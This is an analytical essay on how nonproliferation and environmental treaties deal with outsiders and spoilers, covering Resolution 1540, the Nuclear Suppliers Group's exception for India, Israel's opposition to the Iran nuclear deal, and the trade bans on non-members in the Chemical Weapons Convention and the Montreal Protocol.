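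Each government still had to write the law, and the word "appropriate" left much to its judgement. The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, told the Security Council in March 2023 that 185 of the 193 UN members had filed a first report on their measures, but only 38 had submitted a voluntary action plan. A report lists measures without proving that customs officers enforce them, so the number of reports is weak evidence of what a smuggler would face. The committee's chair had acknowledged a year earlier that gaps remained, despite significant progress.

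The resolution also has a narrower target than its title suggests, because it defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If Pakistan's government had authorised Khan's sales, the government's duty to restrain non-state actors would not have covered those sales, although other rules might have.

### Malaysia's law

Malaysia shows that the duty could lead to real change, though slowly. The trade ministry, MITI, says the cabinet decided in October 2005 that existing controls were inadequate, and it traces that decision to Resolution 1540. Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April and May 2010, more than six years after police found no law covering SCOPE's exports.

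Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act filled the gaps that the Khan case had exposed. The headings of the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) cover exports, transit, transshipment, brokering, unlisted items and restricted buyers. The law also applies to some conduct abroad. It would now cover both a businessman who arranged a deal like Tahir's and a port that only handled the goods. Malaysia later used the law to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

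A company that exports listed goods without a permit faces a minimum fine of 10 million ringgit, according to Conventus Law (2017). Suppose SCOPE had expected a profit of 3 million ringgit on its 13-million-ringgit order. By the earlier condition for deterrence, that fine would outweigh the profit if the chance of punishment were above 30%. A lower chance would be enough if the managers also feared prison. But if the police were right that the managers did not know what the parts were for, the penalty would help only by making them ask more questions about the customer.

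Malaysia still has to balance security against trade. Conventus Law reports that the government amended the act in 2017 after industry pushed to keep the country competitive as a trading hub. According to The Star's *Integrated controls on shipment of strategic goods* (2021), only two other Southeast Asian countries, Singapore and the Philippines, had by then an export control law that could apply to crimes committed abroad. Traders who found Malaysia too strict could move to a country in the region without such a law.

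### Is the suppliers' club a cartel?

Many countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group see it as a cartel of rich exporters that withholds technology from everyone else. The founders expected this criticism. French officials worried in 1975 about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and the group published its guidelines in 1978 partly to answer the charge that it was secret.

The NSG replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and that each member makes its own licensing decisions. Members have refused licences to few NPT states, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Most NSG governments also import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as other buyers. Any country may declare that it follows the guidelines, and any supplier may apply to join.

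Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) still compete for lawful sales, whereas a cartel restricts output to raise prices. This is a good answer to the charge that the NSG is an economic cartel. Commercial interests did play a part, since France wanted common rules in the 1970s partly to stop suppliers from using weaker safeguards to win orders. But a rule against competing on safeguards is different from an agreement to sell less.

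The political charge is harder to answer, because the NSG itself acknowledges that outsiders had no part in writing requirements that apply to them. A country that adopts the guidelines without joining gains no rights by doing so. In November 1975, the founders discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. In 1991, Russia again suggested including major customers such as India. Members chose a smaller group, which could agree more easily, but this gave outsiders a lasting reason to resent its rules.

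### The exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards barred most nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had unsafeguarded programmes. In July 2005 the United States announced that it wanted to trade with India anyway, which required the group's consent. On 6 September 2008 its 45 member governments agreed by consensus to an exception (Squassoni 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand reportedly resisted American pressure the longest.

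NSG members could now supply India's civilian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. India promised to separate those facilities from its military ones, accept wider inspections, follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to give up its nuclear weapons or join the NPT.

The case for the exception is that India had a large nuclear industry and was unlikely to join the treaty on its terms. If India followed the export guidelines, it was less likely to become an alternative supplier. This was a gain for export control compared with another decade of exclusion, although India's promises on testing and exports were voluntary.

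The Arms Control Association objected that imported fuel would free India's limited domestic uranium for bombs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India mined 400 tonnes a year and its civilian reactors needed 350. That would leave 50 tonnes for the military. If imports fuelled the civilian reactors, all 400 would be available. However, India would produce more weapons only if it wanted them and if a shortage of uranium, rather than of money or equipment, had been limiting production.

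The damage to the rule is clearer. Nuclear trade was one of the main rewards for giving up the bomb and accepting full inspection, and the NSG had now granted much of it to India, which had done neither. India's own nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Countries that had accepted the NPT's terms could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so. Parties to the draft AI chip treaties modelled on the NPT would face the same choice if a large state held out for long enough.

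The members kept some limits, although India wanted a "clean" exception, without special conditions. Some governments wanted an explicit ban on selling India equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Arms Control Today reports that they dropped this demand, partly at the urging of the United States, because they expected the group to adopt a separate rule excluding countries outside the NPT.

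India then applied to join the NSG. The group reached no decision at its June 2016 meeting in Seoul, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). India was still collecting statements of support for its bid in June 2026. Pakistan has also applied without success, and both countries remain outside the NPT. The consensus rule that had brought France into the group helped keep India out, and if India were admitted, the same rule would let it veto Pakistan's membership.

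## The Iran nuclear deal and its outside opponents

Iran built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs from Khan's network. In July 2015 it agreed to limit that programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Israel and the Gulf states were not part of the talks. Most outsiders in the earlier cases damaged an agreement while pursuing money or weapons, but Israel's government openly wanted this one to fail.

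Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. The main limits, from USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), which reproduces the text, and a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association (2021), were:

| Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years |
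| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years |
| No work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive | Permanent |

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, put Iran's at two to three months before the negotiations and about a year under the full limits.

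The participants also promised not to take any action that would undermine the deal, but Israel had made no such promise. The deal was also easy for a participant to leave, because it was a political commitment and not a treaty. President Obama did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, but the next president could withdraw on his own authority.

### Why a neighbour might prefer no deal

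Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made two main objections to the deal in a speech reprinted in USIP's *Netanyahu Speech*. He said it would leave Iran with thousands of centrifuges and a short breakout time. Worse, in his view, its limits would expire in about a decade, so Iran could get the bomb even without breaking the deal.

He overstated the second point, because the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would last 15 years and the ban on weapons work had no end date. But his concern was reasonable. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* also describes an agreement that lifts restrictions until Iran has a large nuclear industry, in the hope that Iran will not misuse it.

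Netanyahu also objected that sanctions relief would give Iran more money for its allied militias in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain shared this fear. Unlike most Americans, their people lived within range of Iranian missiles, which the deal did not limit.

A simple calculation shows how this could divide a neighbour from a distant power. Let *B* be the harm from an Iranian bomb, and let *R* be the harm a country suffers when Iran spends its new money on missiles and militias. If the probability of a bomb is pₙ without a deal and p_d with one, a country gains from the deal when

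(pₙ − p_d)B > R

Suppose everyone agrees that the deal cuts the probability from 30% to 20%, and that *B* is 100. The deal is then worth 10 before counting *R*. A distant country with an *R* of 2 gains from it, but a neighbour with an *R* of 15 would be better off without it, even though the deal works as intended. Netanyahu went further and claimed that the deal would make a bomb more likely, in which case Israel should oppose it even if *R* were zero.

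The Gulf states disagreed about the deal. Oman hosted the secret American–Iranian talks that helped lead to an interim deal in 2013. After a meeting in Doha in August 2015, Qatar's foreign minister called the final deal the best available option. Saudi Arabia supported it cautiously in public, but joined the Emirates and Bahrain in welcoming the American withdrawal in 2018.

### The speech to Congress

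Netanyahu addressed the US Congress on 3 March 2015, during the talks. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, had reportedly invited him without consulting the White House. The day before, Netanyahu had spoken at the annual conference of AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, according to MPR News' *Netanyahu blasts 'a very bad deal' with Iran in speech to Congress* (2015). RNZ (2015) reported that he faced a close election at home two weeks later and that he denied meddling in American politics.

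Netanyahu told Congress that the alternative was "a much better deal" that would keep the restrictions in place until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to annihilate Israel. He argued that if Iran walked out of the talks, it would come back because it needed an agreement more than the Americans did.

Obama replied that this was not a viable alternative. He added that Netanyahu had given similar warnings about the interim deal, including that Iran would break it, and that none had come true.

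It is unclear which of Stedman's categories fits Israel. A government that would accept a better deal seems like a limited spoiler, which others can satisfy with concessions. But Netanyahu's conditions required Iran to change its whole foreign policy. If no Iranian government would ever have accepted them, his opposition was total in practice, even if he would have accepted a better deal in principle.

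The lobbying failed in its immediate aim. That summer a group founded by AIPAC ran a large advertising campaign against the deal. In September, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to bring a resolution against the deal to a final vote, but 60 votes were needed.

The speech may still have made the deal less durable. More than 50 Democrats stayed away, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, complained beforehand that the visit had "injected a degree of partisanship". An agreement that only one party supports is at risk whenever the other wins the White House. However, Republicans needed little persuading from an outsider. Six days after the speech, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke any such agreement.

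### The nuclear archive

Israel admits that agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018 and took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. On 30 April Netanyahu presented the material on television, saying it contained some 55,000 pages and as many computer files. Most of the records concerned a weapons programme that Iran had largely halted in 2003. Iran called the records fabrications, but American officials judged them authentic.

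President Trump announced the American withdrawal eight days later and cited the archive in his speech. Yet Netanyahu had shown no evidence that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits on uranium or centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials had regularly confirmed that Iran was complying. Mike Pompeo, soon to be secretary of state, had told senators a month before the withdrawal that he had seen no evidence of a breach.

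The archive was more relevant to Iran's separate promise under the JCPOA to finish answering the IAEA's questions about its past nuclear work by October 2015. The documents suggested that some of Iran's answers had been false, and they helped inspectors decide where to look. In 2019 the IAEA found traces of uranium at Turquzabad, a site near Tehran that Netanyahu had named in September 2018. Iran never gave an explanation that satisfied the agency. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, partly because of undeclared material at Turquzabad and other sites.

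### Sabotage while talks were expected or under way

Joe Biden promised during the 2020 campaign to return to the deal if Iran did too. Talks on how to do this began in Vienna on 6 April 2021. Four attacks took place in the year around them:

| Date | Attack | State of diplomacy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020 | Explosion at a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site | Four months before the American election | Iran announced a replacement hall inside a mountain |
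| 27 November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons programme | Three weeks after Biden's victory | Parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections |
| 11 April 2021 | Explosion and power failure at Natanz | Five days into the Vienna talks | Iran began enriching to 60% |
| 23 June 2021 | Attack on a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj | Three days after a round of talks ended | Iran kept the IAEA from replacing damaged cameras until December |

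Iran blamed Israel for all four, and much of the press attributed them to Israel too. Israel has not formally admitted them, although in a 2021 interview Yossi Cohen, a former head of Mossad, hinted strongly at Israeli involvement.

The timing doesn't prove that Israel wanted to stop the talks. Israel had strong reasons to destroy centrifuges whether or not diplomats were meeting, and the first attack came when no talks were scheduled. Disrupting diplomacy may have been a welcome side effect or part of the purpose.

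The United States denied any role in the April 2021 explosion. The denial matters because, in Kydd and Walter's model, an attack damages trust most when the other side could have prevented it. Iran stayed at the talks but responded by enriching uranium to 60%, a level that takes nearly all the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The attacks probably set back centrifuge production while giving Iran a reason, or an excuse, to shorten its breakout time in another way.

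### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in March 2025 and gave Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. Oman mediated, and the two sides met five times. The main dispute was whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. A sixth round was due in Muscat on 15 June.

Israel attacked on 13 June, hitting nuclear sites and killing military commanders and scientists. Iran then pulled out of the talks. Israel claimed responsibility and argued that Iran was close to a bomb. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% and the IAEA could no longer fully account for its programme. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites.

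Whether Israel was spoiling American diplomacy is disputed. On the night Israel attacked Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack a "unilateral action". In November Trump said he had been very much in charge of it. If Trump was right, the United States had approved the attack while it was a party to the talks, and Israel was acting more as its partner in coercing Iran than as an outsider wrecking the negotiations.

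The original deal ended that autumn. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore UN sanctions in September 2025. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October, the day the Security Council had already been due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

New talks began in February 2026, and on the 28th the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April. Under a memorandum in June, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree On Roadmap Toward Reaching Final Deal, Mediators Say* reported that mediators then announced a plan for a final settlement within 60 days that included an end to fighting in Lebanon. The settlement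 therefore depended partly on Israel, which was fighting in Lebanon but was not a party to the negotiations. On 8 July the ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

Trump rejected an Iranian peace plan in September, and Qatari mediation in late October brought no breakthrough (The Business Times, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish*, 2026). On 20 November, CBS reported that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive (JNS, *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’*, 2026). By 4 December, mediation had almost stalled and no nuclear agreement was in force. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that day that Iran was still open to dialogue although it had been attacked three times during negotiations (the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng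 đàm phán mới*).

### Who ended the 2015 deal?

The case that outside pressure was decisive in 2018 rests partly on a video, broadcast by Israeli television that July, in which Netanyahu told members of his party that Israel had persuaded Trump to leave the deal. Trump's stated objections to the expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its support for militias also resembled those in Netanyahu's 2015 speech.

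However, Netanyahu had an incentive to claim credit, and many Republicans had held the same objections in 2015. Trump promised to dismantle the deal during his 2016 campaign. In January 2018, months before Netanyahu presented the archive, Trump threatened to leave the deal that May unless the Europeans helped him fix its flaws. In March he fired Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, who had wanted to stay in. American politics therefore explains the withdrawal better than Israeli pressure does, although Israel gave Trump arguments and dramatic evidence for a decision he already wanted to make.

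The deal's terms also contributed to the American withdrawal. The expiry dates gave critics an argument that grew stronger each year, and the deal's legal form let the president end American participation alone. A treaty might have lasted longer, but the United States also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them in steps it described as a response to the sanctions. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months. The decline began before the sabotage of 2020 and resulted mostly from decisions in Washington and Tehran.

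Outsiders may have had more influence on the attempt to restore the deal. The Arms Control Association (2022) thought in February that Iran could still undo most of its breaches within three months. But Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry into undeclared sites, which became one of the main obstacles that summer. Since much of the inquiry stemmed from the archive, the archive may have done more to prevent the deal's restoration than to end the deal in the first place. Iran could have removed that obstacle by giving the inspectors credible answers.

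Israel's role is clearest in 2025, when its attack led directly to the cancellation of a scheduled round of talks. The talks might have failed anyway, because the two sides still disagreed about enrichment.

### Exposing a violation and wrecking a deal

Israel's defence of its conduct is that it exposed violations that inspectors had missed and prevented Iran from building a bomb. An outsider that exposes a violation can strengthen an agreement, because the parties then know something they need to know in order to enforce it. An outsider that wants to wreck an agreement wants it to end whether or not anyone has broken it. The same disclosure can serve both purposes, so it helps to ask a few questions about it:

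- Is the information true, and can someone independent check it?
- Does it concern something the agreement actually forbids?
- Does the outsider give the parties or inspectors a chance to act on it?
- Would the outsider accept the agreement if the violator put things right?

The archive passes the first test, since the IAEA found uranium at places connected with it. It partly passes the second, because it cast doubt on Iran's answers about the past but not on its compliance with the limits. Israel shared material with the IAEA, but Netanyahu presented the archive less than two weeks before Trump's deadline and used it to argue for leaving the deal. He had long called for the deal to be ended or completely revised, so no correction by Iran was likely to satisfy him. The disclosure therefore exposed deception and also served a campaign to end the agreement. Under an agreement on AI compute,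 intelligence about a secret data centre could likewise both expose deception and help opponents who want to end the agreement.

Sabotage does not reveal hidden nuclear work, so it has to be defended on the grounds that it helps prevent Iran from getting a weapon. Israel can point out that Iran had no known nuclear weapon in late 2026, after its enemies had spent years destroying centrifuges and killing scientists. Military action can also stop nuclear work, which inspectors can only report, as Netanyahu argued about North Korea in 2015.

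The reply is that the deal was preventing more. Had it survived, the limit on the number of centrifuges would have expired in early 2026, but the limits on uranium enrichment (3.67%) and on the enriched uranium stockpile (300 kg) would have lasted until 2031. Instead, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium were still hidden in Iran in November 2026, according to Salem's CNN report *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. The attack at Karaj also damaged the inspectors' cameras.

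This comparison cannot show what Iran would have done after 2031. It also attributes the whole collapse to Israel, even though the United States left the deal and Iran chose to enrich uranium to 60%. But attacks on facilities have not removed the uranium that matters most, and inspectors know less about it than they did under the deal.

### Consultation, weapons and a seat at the table

American officials briefed Israel during the talks. In February 2015 the White House acknowledged that it was withholding some details, and complained that Israelis had misrepresented the American position. A common difficulty with consulting an opponent is that information that might reassure it can also help it campaign against the agreement. Consultation could have changed Israel's incentives only by improving the terms or by changing Israel's estimate of p_d, the chance of a bomb under the deal. Netanyahu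 already understood the terms he objected to.

The United States also offered its partners weapons and security guarantees. At Camp David in May 2015, Obama promised the Gulf states faster arms deliveries and help with missile defence. Such help could reduce *R*, the harm they expected from a richer Iran, and so make the deal more acceptable to them. But missile defences do little against militias, which were a large part of their complaint. Former Obama officials later said that the wish to reassure Saudi Arabia had also helped draw them into supporting its war in Yemen.

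US aid did not persuade Israel to accept the deal. Netanyahu opened his speech to Congress by thanking Obama and Congress for military assistance, including the Iron Dome missile defence system, and then asked Congress to reject Obama's policy (Talking Points Memo, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2015). In 2016 the United States promised Israel $38 billion in aid over ten years. Israel could expect substantial aid whether or not it opposed the deal, so the aid gave it little reason to stop. Making the aid conditional would have created an incentive, but a president could not easily have threatened to leave an ally less protected, and Congress would probably have resisted.

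The remaining complaint was that the states most exposed to Iran had no vote on the terms, a grievance that briefings could not remove. Saudi and Emirati officials asked for a role when Biden planned to revive the deal. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, supported including Saudi Arabia, but Iran refused.

Exclusion was probably a real cause of Gulf opposition, but it explains Israel's opposition less well. Iran does not recognise Israel and would not have negotiated with it, and if Israel had gained a veto, it could have blocked the same terms. Qatar was also excluded but still accepted the deal, while the United States helped negotiate it and later withdrew. Gulf participation would have been most useful in separate talks on missiles and militias, the subjects that made *R* so large for Iran's neighbours. Such talks might have failed, but they would have offered the Gulf states something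 the nuclear deal left out.

Saudi policy changed later, mainly for other reasons. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities and briefly halved the kingdom's output. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, and Trump did not retaliate with force. The Saudis could see that they might suffer from an American confrontation with Iran without receiving much protection. They began direct talks with Iran in 2021 and restored diplomatic relations in March 2023, in an agreement that China brokered. In 2025 they welcomed the American–Iranian talks and condemned Israel's attack on Iran.

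Saudi Arabia now had more to lose if diplomacy collapsed. Its own channel to Tehran also let it discuss threats that the nuclear deal did not cover. Neither change depended on trusting Iran. In 2026, Iran repeatedly fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, which confirmed the danger. In early December, with the Houthis still attacking Saudi Arabia, Vice President JD Vance met senior Qatari and Emirati representatives to coordinate channels to Iran, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*. The Emirates had welcomed the end of the 2015 deal but were now helping to maintain diplomacy with Iran.

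## Trade bans on non-members in the chemical weapons and ozone treaties

The United States tried to win over the Iran deal's outside opponents one at a time, with briefings, weapons and guarantees. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, instead set a general rule that members would stop trading some of the goods each treaty covered with non-members. A country that stayed outside would lose trade, and would lose more as other countries joined.

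### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its authors could not ban every chemical that might go into a weapon, because industry needs many of them. They sorted the chemicals into three schedules, which a background paper in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) introduces:

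| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and their close ingredients, with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | Banned |
| 2 | Risky chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, found in some inks | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

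Under the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, members may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members or receive them from non-members. The ban began three years after the convention took effect, which gave governments time to join first.

During those three years an exporter needed an end-use certificate from the buyer's government, and Acts Online shows that the same rule applies to Schedule 3. The certificate must state:

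- that the buyer will use the chemicals only for purposes the convention permits
- that nobody will transfer them again
- their types and quantities
- what they are for
- the names and addresses of the end users.

Like CoCom's import certificates, certificates of this kind are reliable only if the buyer's government is honest. The convention's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visit declared plants in member states, but non-members have no duty to admit them. A complete ban doesn't rely on a non-member's promises. It also applies to non-members that have no chemical weapons, so an honest ink manufacturer in such a country has a reason to press its government to join.

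### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and to clean electronics. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere wherever on earth they escape. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), governments agreed in 1987 to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. They later required developed countries to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995.

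If only some countries cut CFC production, factories could move to the others and export from there, which economists call *leakage*. A country that merely benefited from the protected ozone layer would be a free rider, but one that took over the members' CFC production for profit would become a spoiler, even if it didn't aim to undermine the treaty.

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with non-members to prevent this:

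- From January 1990 members had to stop importing the main CFCs, and halons (used in fire extinguishers), from non-members.
- From January 1993 they also had to stop exporting them. The 1987 text in UNEP's *Article 4* applied this rule only to developing-country members, but amendments extended it to all.
- A list of products containing these chemicals, including refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols, took effect in May 1992. Members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members.
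- Members were also to consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. They dropped the idea in 1993, because a CFC used to clean a circuit board may leave no detectable trace.

The Montreal Protocol also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-member would then have a consumption of 100 tonnes, not 80.

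A non-member could avoid the ozone treaty's trade bans without joining the treaty. Under the amended text in UNEP's *Article 4*, members may trade with a non-member if they determine that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to show this. An archived official note from the Global Atmosphere Division gave non-members until 31 March 1993 to report. The 1987 exemption covered only imports from such a country, while the amended one also covers exports to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar exemption from its Schedule 2 ban.

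The exemption made the ozone restrictions easier to defend under world trade rules, which generally require a country to treat its trading partners alike. The OECD points out that, because of the exemption, members do not discriminate on the basis of membership alone. By 1997 no country had brought a trade dispute over the protocol.

### Time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. They were reluctant to limit their growth to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol therefore gave a ten-year grace period to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. They could use CFCs until 2010, and developed countries could produce up to 15% above their own limits to supply them.

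The trade ban made joining the ozone treaty attractive to a small country without a CFC industry, even if it wanted to keep using CFCs. It could buy them legally for years if it joined, but would lose access to members' supplies if it didn't.

In 1990 the members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set its budget at $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover India and China. They then agreed to $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. By July 2007, contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

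According to the OECD, the money also led some recipients to quickly acquire more capacity to make ozone-depleting substances so that they could claim more compensation for closing it.

### The point at which joining pays

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) regards the trade restrictions as the Montreal Protocol's main incentive for countries to join and comply. An Inside Climate News article about his views, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, describes how the restrictions could produce a tipping point. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

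Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country outside a treaty earns 10 from extra sales, but loses 2 in trade for each member. If there are *m* members, its net gain from staying out is

10 − 2*m*

With two members, staying out is worth 6. With five, the gain and loss from staying out are equal, and with six or more, joining is better.

If 20 identical countries face this choice, the treaty can either collapse or include everyone. A treaty with three members would collapse, because a member that left would lose trade with only two partners and gain 6 overall. A treaty with seven members would attract the other 13. Once all 20 had joined, a country that left would lose 38 in trade and gain 10.

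The example also shows why a trade ban might not be enough to make a country with a large home market join. If such a country loses only 0.5 for each member, it still gains by staying out when all 19 others have joined. But if the members offer it 6 to join, its gain from staying out falls to 4 − 0.5*m*, and it does better by joining once there are nine members.

The threat of a trade ban works only if members are willing to apply it, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett notes that more severe punishments tend to be less credible. He argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because the restrictions also protected members from leakage, which gave members their own reason to impose them.

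Barrett goes further and says that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. But the import ban was legally binding from January 1990, when many countries had not yet joined. His claim is more plausible for the large trading countries, most of which joined before they could lose much.

### What brought countries into the ozone treaty

By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside it had about 120 million people in total and did not produce or consume significant amounts of the controlled substances. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

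South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade measures mattered. Its production of ozone-depleting substances rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost much more than any help it would get from the fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to the American and European markets.

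South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Its electronics makers had most to fear from a ban on products made with CFCs. Members abandoned that ban as impractical in 1993, so the threat may have influenced South Korea before anyone had shown that customs officers could enforce it.

The cases of India and China suggest that aid was important. Both said clearly that they would join the ozone treaty only if they received enough money. Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, even though the import ban was already in force. Membership then grew quickly. But the restrictions on exports and on finished products began only later, so the slow start doesn't show that the trade measures as a whole would have failed without the fund.

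Industry's interests helped to produce the ozone treaty. In October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Rabe (2026) writes that some major American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that would speed up the use of those chemicals worldwide. In Barrett's view, the companies that lost the CFC market were the best placed to supply the substitutes.

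Some substitutes also turned out to be cheap. Texas Instruments, an American electronics company, saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but manufacturers that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. This helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years, to 2005.

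Cheap substitutes make a trade ban more effective because they reduce what a country gains by staying out. If they cut that gain from 10 to 4 in the example, joining is worthwhile from the third member on. If they cut it to zero, no ban is needed. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the contributions of the different incentives. Most likely, industry's change of position made the treaty possible, aid brought in the countries with large home markets, and the trade measures then made it costly for almost anyone else to stay out.

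### The black market in CFCs

Illegal trade in CFCs continued in countries that had joined the ozone treaty. After developed countries phased out CFCs, people there with old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed refills, and the alternatives cost more than black-market CFCs. The OECD quotes a September 1997 remark in The Economist that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami than CFCs, and it cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year in the mid-1990s.

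The estimate is rough because smugglers do not report their sales. It puts the illegal trade at roughly half the size of the European Union's legal consumption of the main CFCs and halons in 1994, which was about 39,700 tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone. But the EU had consumed 343,000 tonnes in 1986, and the black market replaced only a small part of what the EU and other rich countries had given up.

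The smugglers depended mainly on differences between members. Developing countries could still produce CFCs legally, and Russia, a member, was still producing them in breach of its limits. Developed countries also allowed trade in recycled CFCs, so a smuggler could label new ones as recycled. Smugglers also declared shipments as passing through a country and then sold them there. A ban on trade with non-members could not stop any of this.

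In 1997 members of the ozone treaty agreed to require import and export licences from 2000, so that customs officers in different countries could compare their records. They also banned any country still producing a substance in breach of its limits from exporting recycled supplies of it. But they were less willing to punish fellow members than outsiders, and rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

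### The countries outside the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force 180 days after Hungary became the 65th country to ratify it. Another 22 countries ratified it in those 180 days, according to the law journal DJILP, so it started with 87 members. It had 189 by September 2013 (Global Issues, *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large*, 2013) and 193 in November 2026 (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*).

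There is little evidence that the ban on Schedule 2 trade caused this growth. The Arms Control Association lists Azerbaijan as ratifying in February 2000, two months before the ban began, but Argentina, Australia and Austria had ratified by 1995, and Afghanistan and Andorra did not ratify until 2003. Many governments wanted to eliminate chemical weapons, and they had much weaker reasons to stay out of the chemical weapons treaty than a country with a profitable CFC industry had to stay out of the ozone treaty.

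OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) names four countries that had not joined:

- Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. It sends observers to the annual conference.
- Egypt has not signed, but keeps in contact with the organisation.
- North Korea has not signed and does not respond to invitations.
- South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not signed but takes part in meetings as an observer.

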